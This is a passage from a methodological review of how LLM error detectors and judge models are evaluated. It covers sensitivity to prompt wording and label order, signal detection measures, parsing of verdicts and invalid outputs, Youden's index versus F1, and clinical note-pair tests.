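Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured the two separately. They gave 25 models pairs of instructions that ask for the same decision in different words, and also repeated the instructions unchanged. The cost of rewording is then

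ΔJSS = (agreement between two wordings) − (agreement between repeats of one wording)

where JSS, the "Judge Sensitivity Score", is the share of items on which the two verdicts match. A negative value means that rewording changes more verdicts than repetition does.

One of their four tasks is close to error detection. The models judged whether each of 250 statements from TruthfulQA, a question set about common misconceptions, was factually correct. The two instructions in one pair were "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", both with a YES or NO answer. The single statements are simpler than ReaLMistake items, which are whole responses to a task. The table gives agreement in percent for six of the models.

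| Model | Same wording twice | Two wordings | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2 | 97.6 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99.0 | 96.0 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100.0 | 95.6 | 4.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6 | 91.6 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.8 | 88.4 | 11.4 |
| Magistral Small | 94.4 | 80.4 | 14.0 |

The average drop was 5.7 points across 24 models. The remaining model's answers were too inconsistent for a meaningful comparison. Several models came from the same companies and may share weaknesses. Even after allowing for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that the average was clearly above 2 points, which they had set as the smallest effect of practical interest.

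In the other three tasks, the loss was 3.4 points for choosing the more relevant of two passages, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses, and 18.1 for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. When the researchers reduced the five ratings to "high" and "low", the coherence loss fell to 7.4 points. Most of the extra instability therefore came from the number of options, which is a modest argument for asking detectors for a yes-or-no verdict instead of a score.

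The factuality result looks much better than ReaLMistake's. If a change of wording alters recall by 17 points, the verdict must have changed on at least 17% of the erroneous responses, and on more if some changes cancelled out. But the two experiments differ too much to show how far detectors have improved. Replacing "factually correct" with "accurate" is a milder change than replacing "error" with "valid", and Bellibatlu and colleagues excluded instructions that reverse the question.

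Larger models don't always give steadier verdicts. Among three sizes of Qwen 3, the 8-billion-parameter model lost 6.0 points on factuality, the 14-billion one lost 4.2 and the 32-billion one lost 4.4. The newest Gemini model did very well, but its training could explain this as much as its general ability.

The agreement scores also do not show whether a wording made the models call more statements false or helped them find more of the false ones, because Bellibatlu and colleagues did not compare the changed verdicts with an answer key. A model that makes the same errors under both wordings gets a perfect agreement score.

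A small drop in agreement after rewording can also be misleading. When the researchers called Claude Haiku 4.5 directly, its factuality verdicts agreed 100% of the time between repeats and 95.6% between the two wordings, a drop of 4.4 points. When they ran it through an agent program that sent items in batches of 50, the drop was only 1.0 point, from 91.0% to 90.0%. The model was less consistent overall in the agent program, and the drop was smaller because agreement between repeats fell more than agreement between wordings.

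In an experiment cited by Bellibatlu and colleagues, Yagubyan ran each evaluation 50 times and found that switching between equivalent prompts changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases. This is more worrying than a change in a single run, since 50 repeats should average out most of the noise. However, the experiment covered only two models from one company.

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid ways of reading a model's answer. This could account for part of the ReaLMistake result, because the program that reads the verdicts searches for different phrases with each prompt wording. A detector that tends to write "is invalid" instead of "is not valid" would lose recall for reasons unrelated to its judgment. The argument applies less well to *JudgeSense*, where the models chose from a few short answers and most models almost never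 gave an unreadable answer on factuality.

### Swapping labels in content moderation

The most informative newer test of label order comes from content moderation, where a model decides whether to flag a text as harmful. This task differs from error detection because a harmful text may be accurate, but the format is similar. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked models to choose between (A), flag the text, and (B), do not flag it. Hu swapped the letters of the two options in one variation, and reworded the instruction but kept the letters the same in another.

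Hu tested rewording and the letter swap on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three sets of about 200 items, which makes 12 combinations. About half of the items in each set were harmful. For each combination, Hu recorded whether the model made more false alarms or more misses. Rewording left this result unchanged in 11 of the 12 combinations. The letter swap reversed it in four, two each for Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B.

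This makes rewording look safer than it was, because a model's error rate can change a great deal without changing direction. XSTest mixes harmless requests that sound dangerous with truly unsafe ones. With the original prompt, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 97% of the harmless requests. Rewording reduced this to 49%, and swapping the letters reduced it to 33%. The direction stayed the same because all three results count as "too many false alarms".

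The swap also worked in opposite directions on different models. Gemma flagged less in all three sets when "flag" moved from (A) to (B). OLMo flagged far more in two sets and slightly less in the third. An average over both models could show almost no effect of label order, although the order matters to each of them. For the same reason, the average in ReaLMistake may not describe every detector, whichever direction turns out to be right. (The design also cannot distinguish a tendency to choose the letter A from a tendency to choose whatever comes first.)

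These are fairly small models from 2024, and they gave their verdict without explaining it first. The results show that label order can change the verdict, but not how much it affects the best models of late 2026.

### A lower threshold is not better detection

If a new prompt raises recall, the detector may have become better at telling erroneous responses from correct ones, or it may only be flagging more responses. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no decisions, separates these possibilities. In its simplest model, each response produces some amount of evidence for an error, and the detector flags the response when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Erroneous responses produce more evidence on average than correct ones, but the two distributions overlap. Lowering the threshold catches more errors and raises more false alarms without changing the overlap.

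A standard measure of discrimination is

d′ = z(recall) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means that the detector cannot tell the two groups apart. If a prompt only moves the threshold, recall and the false alarm rate both change but d′ does not.

Hu's published rates are enough to calculate d′ before and after the letter swap. The first four rows below are the combinations in which the swap reversed the direction of error. "Ethics" is a set of moral judgments about described actions, and "WildGuard" is a set of requests that includes attempts to trick a model.

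| Model and test set | Harmful items flagged: original / swapped | Acceptable items flagged: original / swapped | d′: original / swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, Ethics | 94% / 54% | 26% / 4% | 2.2 / 1.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, WildGuard | 88% / 70% | 25% / 6% | 1.8 / 2.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B, Ethics | 20% / 98% | 3% / 73% | 1.0 / 1.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B, WildGuard | 67% / 91% | 5% / 31% | 2.1 / 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WildGuard | 79% / 88% | 68% / 36% | 0.3 / 1.5 |

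The swap had the largest effect on OLMo on the Ethics set. It raised the share of immoral actions flagged from 20% to 98%, but also raised the share of acceptable actions flagged from 3% to 73%, so recall alone would be misleading. In the first four rows, the swap mainly moved the threshold. There, d′ changed by at most 0.4 and in no consistent direction, and with only about 100 items of each kind per set, changes of that size could well be chance.

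On WildGuard, by contrast, Llama's discrimination did improve after the swap. It flagged more of the harmful requests and about half as many of the acceptable ones. With the original prompt, it had chosen (A) so often that its verdicts contained little information. Changing the prompt can therefore help, but recall alone is not enough to tell whether it has.

ReaLMistake's precision figures also don't show whether these prompt changes improve error detection. Kamoi and colleagues found no consistent change in precision when the wording or label order raised recall. But precision stays the same only if hits and false alarms grow in proportion, so if recall rises by half, the false alarm rate does too.

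Precision is also insensitive to false alarms when most responses contain errors. Suppose that 62% of responses are erroneous, as with GPT-4's in ReaLMistake, and that a detector has a d′ of 1. If a lower threshold raises its recall from 40% to 57%, its false alarm rate rises from 11% to 21%, but its precision falls only from 86% to 82%. An average over many detectors could easily hide a drop of that size. The effects of wording and order in ReaLMistake could therefore come from changes in threshold alone, although some change in discrimination is also possible. This fits the researchers' conclusion that prompt biases offer no easy way to improve detectors.

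### What a tester can do

The simplest precaution is to copy ReaLMistake's design and run every wording with every label order on every response. *JudgeSense* gave each item only one pair of wordings. That is enough to measure instability in general, but it cannot show whether one wording is more stable than another, because different wordings were tested on different items. Two wordings and two orders require four verdicts per response, which cost little compared with expert labels.

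Researchers should also run at least one prompt twice without changing it. If the detector's verdict changes on 8% of responses between identical runs, a 9% disagreement between two wordings is very weak evidence that wording affects the verdict.

Testers should then report recall and the false alarm rate for each prompt, as well as the average. The average is useful for comparing models because it depends less on the choice of any one prompt. With the "detect errors" prompt that lists "error" first, GPT-3.5 Turbo's recall on GPT-4's maths responses was 31 points higher than GPT-4-0125's. Over all four prompts and the full set of responses, the lead was less than 5 points. Someone who plans to use a detector also needs the figures for the prompt it will receive.

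It also helps to report how often the prompts agree on individual responses, because two prompts with the same recall can catch different errors. If each prompt finds 60 of 100 errors, they may have as few as 20 in common, in which case only one prompt would catch each of the other 80.

A tester looking for the best prompt should choose it on one set of labelled responses and measure it on another. Otherwise, the winning prompt's score will be partly luck, and with differences as large as those in ReaLMistake, that luck could easily exceed the real difference between two detectors.

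## Reading the verdict and handling invalid outputs

A tester needs a single verdict from a detector's reply, which is often several paragraphs long. A short program called a parser usually extracts the verdict. Some replies contain no verdict, or none that the parser recognises, and the tester has to decide how to score them.

### Searching for fixed phrases

Kamoi and colleagues used a simple parser that searches the whole reply for a verdict phrase, because weaker models often fail to put it at the end. The parser returns "error" if it finds "contains an error" or "response is not valid", and "no error" if it finds "contains no error" or "response is valid". Any other reply is invalid.

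The drawback is that a phrase can appear in a reply without being its verdict. The three invented replies below all mean "no error".

| Reply | Phrases the parser finds |
|---|---|
| "I see no sign that the response contains an error." | "contains an error" |
| "The response does not contain an error." | None, because the verb is "contain" |
| "I must check whether the response contains an error. [...] Therefore, the model response contains no error." | Both |

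The parser classifies the first reply as "error" and the second as invalid. How it classifies the third depends on which phrase it checks for first, which the paper does not specify. If it checks for the error phrases first, a detector that only repeats the question gets an "error" verdict. With the "valid" wording, repeating the question adds the phrase "response is valid" instead, which cannot produce a false "error". The parser may therefore explain a little of the higher recall with the "detect errors" wording. This effect is probably smaller for the strongest detectors. On the Marla problem, for example, GPT-4-0125 and Claude 3 Opus both ended with the exact sentence the prompt prescribed.

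One strength of the phrases is that no "error" phrase contains a "no error" phrase or the reverse. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes what can happen when one label contains another. A judge model labelled a small model's answers to trivia questions, and the parser looked for CORRECT before INCORRECT, so it read every INCORRECT as CORRECT. It counted 190 correct answers, 10 retracted ones and no incorrect ones. The researchers had already read some wrong answers, so they knew the last count could not be right. They changed the parser to look for INCORRECT first and to match only whole words.

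Counting the verdicts reveals a bug of that size but not an occasional misreading. If a detector lists faulty passages and then withdraws one in the accompanying prose, a parser that reads only the list will keep the flag. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports a hand check of 500 replies to maths problems, in which the parser failed on 1.3% and had a false positive rate of 0.9%. Silent misreadings were thus nearly as common as visible failures, and the only way to find them is to read a sample of replies.

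### How the scoring choice changes the result

Suppose a detector checks 100 responses, 60 of which contain an error. It flags 30 of the 60, passes 15 and gives invalid outputs for the other 15. Of the 40 correct responses, it flags 4, passes 30 and gives invalid outputs for 6.

| Invalid outputs count as | Recall | Correct responses passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No error" | 30/60 = 50% | 36/40 = 90% | 66% |
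| Nothing (dropped) | 30/45 = 67% | 30/34 = 88% | 76% |
| "Error" | 45/60 = 75% | 30/40 = 75% | 75% |
| Wrong in every case | 30/60 = 50% | 30/40 = 75% | 60% |

The replies are the same in every row, so the scoring choice alone changes recall by 25 points. The best choice depends on what happens to an invalid output. If the response goes to the user unless the detector flags it, an invalid output lets the error through and should count as a miss. If a person checks every response without a readable verdict, an invalid output should count as a flag, and the extra false alarms should count too. Dropping invalid outputs makes sense mainly for a system that repeats the request until it gets a verdict, and even then it assumes the missing verdicts would have been about as accurate as the others.

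That assumption is doubtful, because hard items may produce more invalid outputs. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured how often pattern matching failed to find a model's answer to a test question. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, pattern matching failed on 0.1% of replies to ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and on 25.2% of replies to GPQA, a much harder graduate-level set. The studyAI measured answers rather than error verdicts, but if detectors behave similarly, dropping invalid outputs removes many of the responses that are hardest for them to judge and overstates their performance.

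Kamoi and colleagues do not say how they scored invalid outputs, but their recall figures make it very unlikely that they dropped them. GPT-4 wrote 87 erroneous responses in the maths task, and each detector judged them under four prompts, which gave it 348 chances to flag an error. GPT-4-0125's recall of 59.5% corresponds to 207 hits out of 348, and Mistral 7B's 4.3% to 15. All 36 recall figures on GPT-4's responses match a whole number of hits out of the full total, whereas only about a third would by chance. If the researchers had dropped more than a few invalid outputs, the totals would have been smaller and many of the figures would not match.

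So invalid outputs most likely counted as misses, unless there were almost none. Counting them as flags would also fit the totals, but only if Mistral 7B, one of the weakest models in the study, gave at most 15 invalid outputs in 348 attempts. If invalid outputs counted as misses, Mistral's very low recall in maths could come partly from failing to state a verdict properly rather than failing to notice errors.

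Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, tested 15 open models on pairs of clinical notes, one with an inserted error and one without, and excluded any pair with an unreadable verdict. As a check, they replaced the unreadable verdicts with random ones that were right as often as the model's other verdicts. The share of pairs that each model got entirely right changed by less than half a percentage point.

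This is reassuring about the averages, but the test is mild because it assumes the model would have done as well on the missing notes as on the rest. It also averages each model's results over 16 runs, most of which had few invalid outputs. In the worst run, a medical model called UltraMedical 8B gave no readable verdict on 49 of 200 Chinese notes (24.5%). Those notes belong to between 25 and 49 of the 100 pairs. If those pairs counted as failures instead of being excluded, the score for that run would fall by a quarter to a half.

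Another option is to report a range. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) measured how often judges of harmful content changed their verdict after a rewrite. One judge, based on Gemini Flash, gave malformed output in 153 of 735 comparisons, while three others gave none. The upper end of the range counts all 153 as changes, and the lower end leaves them out. Counting all 153 as unchanged would give an even lower value. In the example above, the paper's method would put recall between 67% and 75%. Counting every invalid output as a miss would give a safer lower limit of 50%.

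### Rejections and missing decisions

The scoring choice can also change how two models compare. In *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models write programs to judge solutions instead of judging them directly. Each program can accept a solution, reject it or return no valid decision, for example because it crashed or ran out of time. The paper counts missing decisions in the total, gives them no credit and also reports them separately. The table shows how two models' programs handled 1,566 correct solutions.

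| Model | Accepted | Rejected | No decision | Share accepted | Share accepted if missing decisions are dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 1,012 | 545 | 9 | 65% | 65% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 997 | 325 | 244 | 64% | 75% |

The two models look equally good in one column but differ by 10 points in the next, and their programs need different fixes. GPT-6-astra's programs mostly reject correct solutions outright, which suggests that their checks are too strict, while many of DeepSeek's fail to reach a decision. Across all 19 models, outright rejections made up 57% to 100% of the correct solutions that were not accepted.

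These counts still do not separate the two problems completely. Yin and colleagues count a valid decision when a program catches an internal error and returns "reject". The same can happen with a prompted detector if the surrounding software fills in a default verdict after a failed request. That default may be sensible in a product, but it hides the failure in an evaluation.

### Why a verdict goes missing

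The simplest case is a format failure, where the detector reaches a verdict but expresses it in an unexpected form. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) asked judges for a whole-number score and sometimes got a word such as "high", a range such as "7–8", or a number outside the scale. A more flexible parser can read some of these replies. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses one that removes formatting marks, accepts common variants of the field names and, as a last resort, searches the text for one of the permitted labels. That last step again risks picking up a label the judge only mentioned.

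A reply that reaches the length limit is cut off, and if the explanation comes first, as in the ReaLMistake prompts, the verdict is lost. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026), 5 of 5,496 replies were cut off, but only after all the labels, so the researchers could still read them. Kamoi and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words, which is ample for the short explanations they printed. A newer model that reasons at length may need a higher limit, and a tester who finds truncated replies should raise the limit and run those items again. Testers should also retry failed requests. *A Contradiction Judge* had 17, and all of them returned labels when the researchers repeated the call.

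Repetition is less likely to help when a model refuses to answer. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), models had to judge a person's behaviour as good or bad, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet often declined because it had too little information. The refusal printed in the paper contains both "good" and "bad", so a parser that searched for single words would find a verdict in it.

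A refusal of this kind is close to "not sure", but the two should have separate labels where possible. When a detector examines a response and cannot decide, the user learns that a person should look at it, which a refusal to do the task does not show. ReaLMistake's annotators could choose "not sure", but the detectors could not. A detector that was unsure had to guess or give an invalid output, and the results do not show how often either happened. Allowing "not sure" as a third verdict would fix this, provided that the tester reports how often the detector used it. Otherwise, a detector could improve its accuracy by avoiding hard cases.

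*Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) asked judges for JSON, a standard text format with named fields, and some returned valid JSON with no content. A parser that checks only the format will accept such a reply.

### How often it happens

Current models used as judges can produce very few invalid outputs. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), one judge graded answers to cybersecurity questions 486,620 times. It followed the requested JSON format in every multiple-choice case and in 99.99% of the open-ended ones. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* had no unreadable judgments among 72,620. Each judge in *Inside the Unfair Judge* failed on fewer than 3% of replies.

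Zhang and Beheshti's figures are the closest to zero-shot error detection, and they vary more. In 231 of their 240 runs, at most 5% of the outputs were unreadable. The other nine runs came from the two UltraMedical models, mostly on Chinese and Japanese notes, and from the small Llama 3.2 3B on Chinese notes. In *VerifierBench*, between 0.1% and 11.8% of decisions were missing, depending on the model, but writing a working program is much harder than writing "yes" or "no".

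Invalid outputs are a minor problem for a strong model with a suitable prompt and length limit, but they can be serious for small or specialised models, especially outside English. An average over many runs can hide this difference, so testers should report the rate of invalid outputs for each model and test set.

### Fixed formats

Many model providers let a tester enforce a schema, a fixed set of fields and permitted values, as the model writes, which prevents most format failures. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) asked judges to choose between two responses. When the judges gave verdicts in ordinary text, the parser failed on about 24% of one judge's replies and almost none of the other's. With an enforced schema, at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid for every judge on every test. The paper traces the 24% to a fault in how the replies were generated, so a schema would probably help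 less for a judge without that fault.

It also measures only whether a verdict is readable. None of these works compares a detector's accuracy with and without a fixed format, which could raise or lower accuracy. If a schema puts the verdict before the explanation, the model must decide before writing out any reasoning. A schema that permits only "error" and "no error" also turns some refusals and doubtful replies into guesses. This reduces the rate of invalid output to zero without making the detector any better at finding errors.

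The output format can also change the task. Zhang and Beheshti asked for four lines: a quotation of the faulty text, a short analysis, a confidence from 0 to 100, and "Error: Yes" or "Error: No". Their main English prompt told the model to answer "No" if it could not quote the exact words that were wrong. This rule suits their notes, where each error replaces something in a sentence. It would work poorly for ReaLMistake because many errors there are omissions, as in GPT-4's version of the Marla problem, and a detector cannot quote missing text.

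A direct test would need only two runs of the same detector on the same responses, one in free text and one with a schema, with the explanation before the verdict in both. The comparison should count every response in both totals. If it drops invalid free-text outputs, and these come mostly from hard responses, the schema will seem to reduce accuracy only because its total still includes those responses.

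## Telling detection from a habit of answering "error" or "no error"

A detector that answers "error" to every response has perfect recall and has detected nothing. F1 gives it a good score anyway. If a share p of the responses contain an error, its recall is 1 and its precision is p, so

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

In ReaLMistake, 62.1% of GPT-4's maths problems contain an error, so always answering "error" gives an F1 of 2 × 0.621 / 1.621, or 76.6%. None of the detectors that Kamoi and colleagues tested scored that high on GPT-4's responses. Llama 2's responses contain more errors, so always answering "error" gives an F1 of about 89%. The only detector to score higher was GPT-4-0125, on Llama 2's maths problems, with 90.8% against 88.9%.

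If a program flags a random share q of the responses without reading them, its precision is still p and its recall is q, so its F1 is 2pq / (p + q), which grows with q. On GPT-4's maths problems, the program's F1 would be 55% if it flagged half of the responses, 62% if it flagged as many as contain errors (the random baseline in ReaLMistake), and 77% if it flagged all of them. A detector may therefore have a higher F1 only because it flags more responses.

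### Youden's index

Youden's index, which comes from the evaluation of medical tests, removes this reward for guessing:

J = recall − false alarm rate

Youden's J is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags erroneous and correct responses equally often, so always answering "error" or always answering "no error" scores 0. J is negative when the detector flags correct responses more often than erroneous ones. It is the same whichever verdict a study treats as positive. Some studies instead report balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1) / 2, so a balanced accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing.

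For ReaLMistake, recall and precision are enough to work out the false alarm rate. Of GPT-4's 140 claim-checking responses, 88 contain an error and 52 are correct. Llama 2 70B had a recall of 83.2%, or about 73.2 hits per prompt. Its precision was 62.4%, so it flagged 73.2 / 0.624 ≈ 117.3 responses, of which 44.1 were false alarms. That is 85% of the correct responses, so J is 0.83 − 0.85 = −0.02. The same steps give the other rows.

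| Detector | Hits (of 88) | False alarms (of 52) | Recall | False alarm rate | J | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "error" | 88 | 52 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 77.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 73.2 | 44.1 | 83% | 85% | −0.02 | 69.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 34.0 | 9.5 | 39% | 18% | 0.20 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4-0125 | 10.5 | 0.6 | 12% | 1% | 0.11 | 20.8 |

These values are approximate because they are calculated from recall and precision averaged over four prompts. Llama 2 70B's J is −0.01 instead of −0.02 when calculated from its published accuracy. Both values are below GPT-4-0125's J, although Llama 2 70B's F1 was more than three times as high. The experts' J was about 0.88 on their sample of 35 responses.

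Response bias still partly affects Youden's index, since a very strict detector gets a low value even if it discriminates fairly well. In the signal detection model, a detector with a d′ of 1 has a J of 0.38 at the best threshold, but only about 0.1 if it is so strict that it finds 12% of the errors. GPT-4-0125's low J may therefore reflect extreme caution as much as poor discrimination. The data are insufficient to tell, because the model's false alarm rate is based on an average of about half a false alarm per prompt.

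Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give another reason to use the index. Researchers often use a detector to compare how many errors two models make, and for that purpose not every verdict has to be right. If a model's true error rate is e, the detector flags a share

f = recall × e + false alarm rate × (1 − e)

of its responses. When e changes, f changes by J times as much. With a J of 0.6, two models with error rates of 10% and 20% will appear 6 points apart, and with a J of 0 they will look identical. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, describe the same factor in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from verdicts on its own responses. There J scales the learning signal, provided that the checker's mistakes are random among the correct responses and among the incorrect ones.

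The choice of measure can also decide which of two detectors looks better. Collot and colleagues compared two judges on 1,000 items, 83 of which were violations. Judge A found 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B found 47 and raised 69. Judge B scored higher on accuracy (90% against 85%) and F1 (47% against 45%), but Judge A scored higher on J (0.61 against 0.49). Collot and colleagues call A the better judge, which is right for comparing models. Someone who has to review every flag might reasonably prefer B, because A's 16 extra hits came with 64 extra false alarms.

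### How the base rate changes precision

If recall and the false alarm rate stay the same, precision and F1 still depend on how many responses contain errors, but J does not. The table shows scores for one detector, with 90% recall and a 10% false alarm rate, on three sets of 1,000 responses.

| Wrong responses | Hits | False alarms | Precision | F1 | F1 of always "error" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
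| 600 (60%) | 540 | 40 | 93% | 92% | 75% |
| 200 (20%) | 180 | 80 | 69% | 78% | 33% |
| 50 (5%) | 45 | 95 | 32% | 47% | 10% |

The detector in the last row may still be worth using, even though about two in three of its flags are false alarms. Of the 860 responses it passes, 5 contain an error, a rate of 0.6% compared with 5% among all responses. Whether this justifies checking the 140 flagged responses by hand depends on how much harm a missed error would do.

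A tester can use this arithmetic to predict precision at a new base rate only if recall and the false alarm rate stay the same. They may not, because stronger models' errors tend to be harder to detect. Recall measured on a weak model's responses may therefore overstate recall on a strong model's.

### Pairs of clinical notes

Another way to expose response bias is to give a detector two texts that are identical except for the error. In August 2026, Zhang and Beheshti did this with 15 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, five of them specialised in medicine. They used clinical notes with inserted errors rather than model responses. Each erroneous note differs from its correct version by one sentence. In the paper's example, the correct note names the bacterium *Haemophilus influenzae* and the erroneous one names *Streptococcus pneumoniae*. The models judged each note separately.

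The four test sets were two in English (286 and 104 pairs), one in Chinese (100) and one in Japanese (190). Zhang and Beheshti gave each model a neutral prompt, with a request for a standard review by a skilled doctor, and a conservative one, with an instruction to prefer "no error" if the note was ambiguous. They ran each prompt with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next piece of text, and with sampling, in which the choice is partly random. This makes four runs per model and test set, or 240 in all.

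The main measure is the both-correct rate, the share of pairs in which a model flags the erroneous note and passes the correct one. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0%, and guessing by coin flip scores 25% on average because both answers must be right. Thirteen of the 15 models averaged less than 25%. The table shows six models' averages over all four test sets, with J calculated from the published rates.

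| Model | Recall | False alarm rate | J | Both-correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 69.4% | 48.6% | 0.21 | 28.0% |
| UltraMedical 70B | 47.0% | 26.5% | 0.21 | 25.7% |
| MedGemma 27B | 61.2% | 44.0% | 0.17 | 23.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.6% | 48.6% | 0.15 | 20.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.2% | 79.0% | 0.06 | 10.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.2% | 92.8% | 0.01 | 4.6% |

A score below 25% does not necessarily mean that a model discriminates worse than a coin. Recall covers the pairs in which the model flags both notes or only the erroneous one, and the false alarm rate covers those in which it flags both or only the correct one. The pairs with two flags cancel out in the subtraction, so

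J = (share of pairs with both verdicts right) − (share with both verdicts wrong)

Coin-flip guessing would label both notes correctly in 25% of pairs and both incorrectly in another 25%. MedGemma 27B labeled both correctly in 23.1% of pairs but, by this calculation, both incorrectly in only about 6%, so its verdicts contained some information. It gave both notes the same verdict in most pairs, as expected when the notes differ by only one sentence and the model responds to the case as a whole. In all 60 combinations of model and test set, the model labeled both notes correctly less often than it would have if its two verdicts had been independent.

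So the coin-flip comparison makes some models look worse than they were, but none detected errors well. The highest J was 0.21, and many were close to zero.

This failure was not visible in the F1 scores. With the neutral prompt, Gemma 3 4B flagged every note in the smaller English set and got an F1 of 0.67, the score for always answering "error" when half of the notes contain one. On the larger English set, the three models with the highest F1 had the three lowest both-correct rates.

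Zhang and Beheshti also tested one commercial model, GPT-5 mini, on the larger English set. It got both notes right in 42.3% of pairs, compared with 24.3% for the best open model on that set and 5.5% for Gemma 3 4B. But its F1 was 0.66, slightly below Gemma's average of 0.68, so an open model can look adequate on F1 while barely distinguishing notes with errors from notes without them. The study provides little evidence about the strongest detectors of late 2026, because GPT-5 mini is a small model from August 2025 and was run only twice, once with each prompt.

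### Bias that changes with the notes and the prompt

A model's bias could change direction between test sets. Qwen 3 8B flagged 36% of the Chinese notes and 69% of the Japanese ones. UltraMedical 8B flagged 42% and 55% of the notes in the two English sets, but under a third of those in Chinese and in Japanese. Zhang and Beheshti describe the bias as dependent on language, but the test sets also differ in their sources and types of error. Language cannot be the only cause, because Llama 3.1 70B flagged 50% of the notes in one English set and 78% in the other. That gap is wider than the gap between the first English set and either the Chinese set (41%) or the Japanese set (57%).

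The prompt could also reverse the bias. Seven of the 15 models did so on at least one test set, flagging 60% or more of the notes with the neutral prompt and under 40% with the conservative one. On the larger English set, for example, the share of notes MedGemma 27B flagged fell from 74.7% to 13.7% (with greedy decoding; sampling gave similar figures). Its recall fell from 83.9% to 19.0%, its false alarm rate from 64.7% to 8.0%, and its F1 from 0.69 to 0.30. But d′ fell only slightly, from about 0.6 to 0.5, so the conservative prompt had mostly moved the threshold and had little effect on the model's ability to detect errors.

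The models often picked out the relevant sentence but misjudged whether it contained an error. When a model flagged both notes of a pair from the larger English set, the text it quoted as the error in the erroneous note matched the altered sentence 69% of the time on average, compared with 12.6% for a sentence picked at random. But in 38% of these pairs, it also quoted the corresponding sentence in the correct note as an error.

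Zhang and Beheshti call this a gap between locating an error and judging it, which may give the models too much credit. The altered sentences concern things such as diagnoses, treatments and causes of infection, which are natural places to look for an error in any note. Zhang and Beheshti acknowledge that the models may partly be responding to prominent medical terms.

The results cover only substitutions, but the method could be extended to omissions and to model responses. An expert who has already found an error in a response could write a minimally corrected version, and the detector would have to flag the original and pass the corrected version.

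### Judges that rarely object

Most of the clinical models flagged too much, but models judging feedback on computer programs flagged too little. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students and then judged all of the feedback. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid, because it made incorrect suggestions or referred to code that was not there.

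The study, which counts "valid" as the positive class, reports that most judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but typically less than 25% of the invalid feedback. With "invalid" as the class to detect, a typical judge had a recall below 25% and a false alarm rate below 4%. More than a quarter of the invalid items went undetected by all 14 judges. The prompt included a worked example, so the judges were not strictly zero-shot.

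Because so little of the feedback was invalid, this leniency raised accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest recall (53.5%) and the highest false alarm rate (16.2%). Its J of 0.37 is better than a typical judge's, which cannot exceed 0.25 if recall is below 25%. But its accuracy at this base rate works out to about 82%, lower than the 92.5% it would get by calling everything valid.

If a judge's recall and false alarm rate are known, its bias can be removed from an estimated error rate. Solving the earlier equation for e gives

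e = (f − false alarm rate) / J

A judge with 25% recall and a 4% false alarm rate flags about 5.6% of the feedback when 7.5% is invalid, and the formula recovers the 7.5%. When J is small, the correction is sensitive to measurement errors. Mismeasuring this judge's false alarm rate as 3% would raise the estimate to 11.7%.

Jain and colleagues therefore used a single regression to estimate an error rate for each of 14 feedback writers and a recall and false alarm rate for each of 14 judges. The regression finds the rates that best reproduce the 196 observed shares of "valid" verdicts, one for each pairing of a judge with a writer. Human labels for some of the writers anchor the estimates. The maximum error in the estimated share of valid feedback was 15.8 percentage points without any labels and 1.2 points with labels for five writers.

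For comparison, the best voting rule, which rejected feedback if at least four of the 14 judges objected, had a maximum error of 2.8 points. The two figures may not be fully comparable, because calibrating on five of the six labelled writers leaves only one for each test, while the voting figure is the worst result over all six.

The regression assumes that each judge has the same recall and false alarm rate for every writer, which is doubtful if some writers make subtler mistakes. It also corrects only the overall error rate, not individual verdicts, so a teacher would learn roughly how much of the feedback was wrong but not which items to remove.

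### Strict on one task, lenient on another

Newer models discriminate much better when they check one stated requirement at a time. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 2,458 such checks. In each, the model judged whether a research report, or the full record of a coding agent's work, satisfied a single requirement. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on the reports (J = 0.89), and GPT-5.4 reached 89.4% on the coding records (J = 0.79). Human annotators averaged 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the coding records. The task is easier than open-ended error detection because the prompt names the requirement to check.

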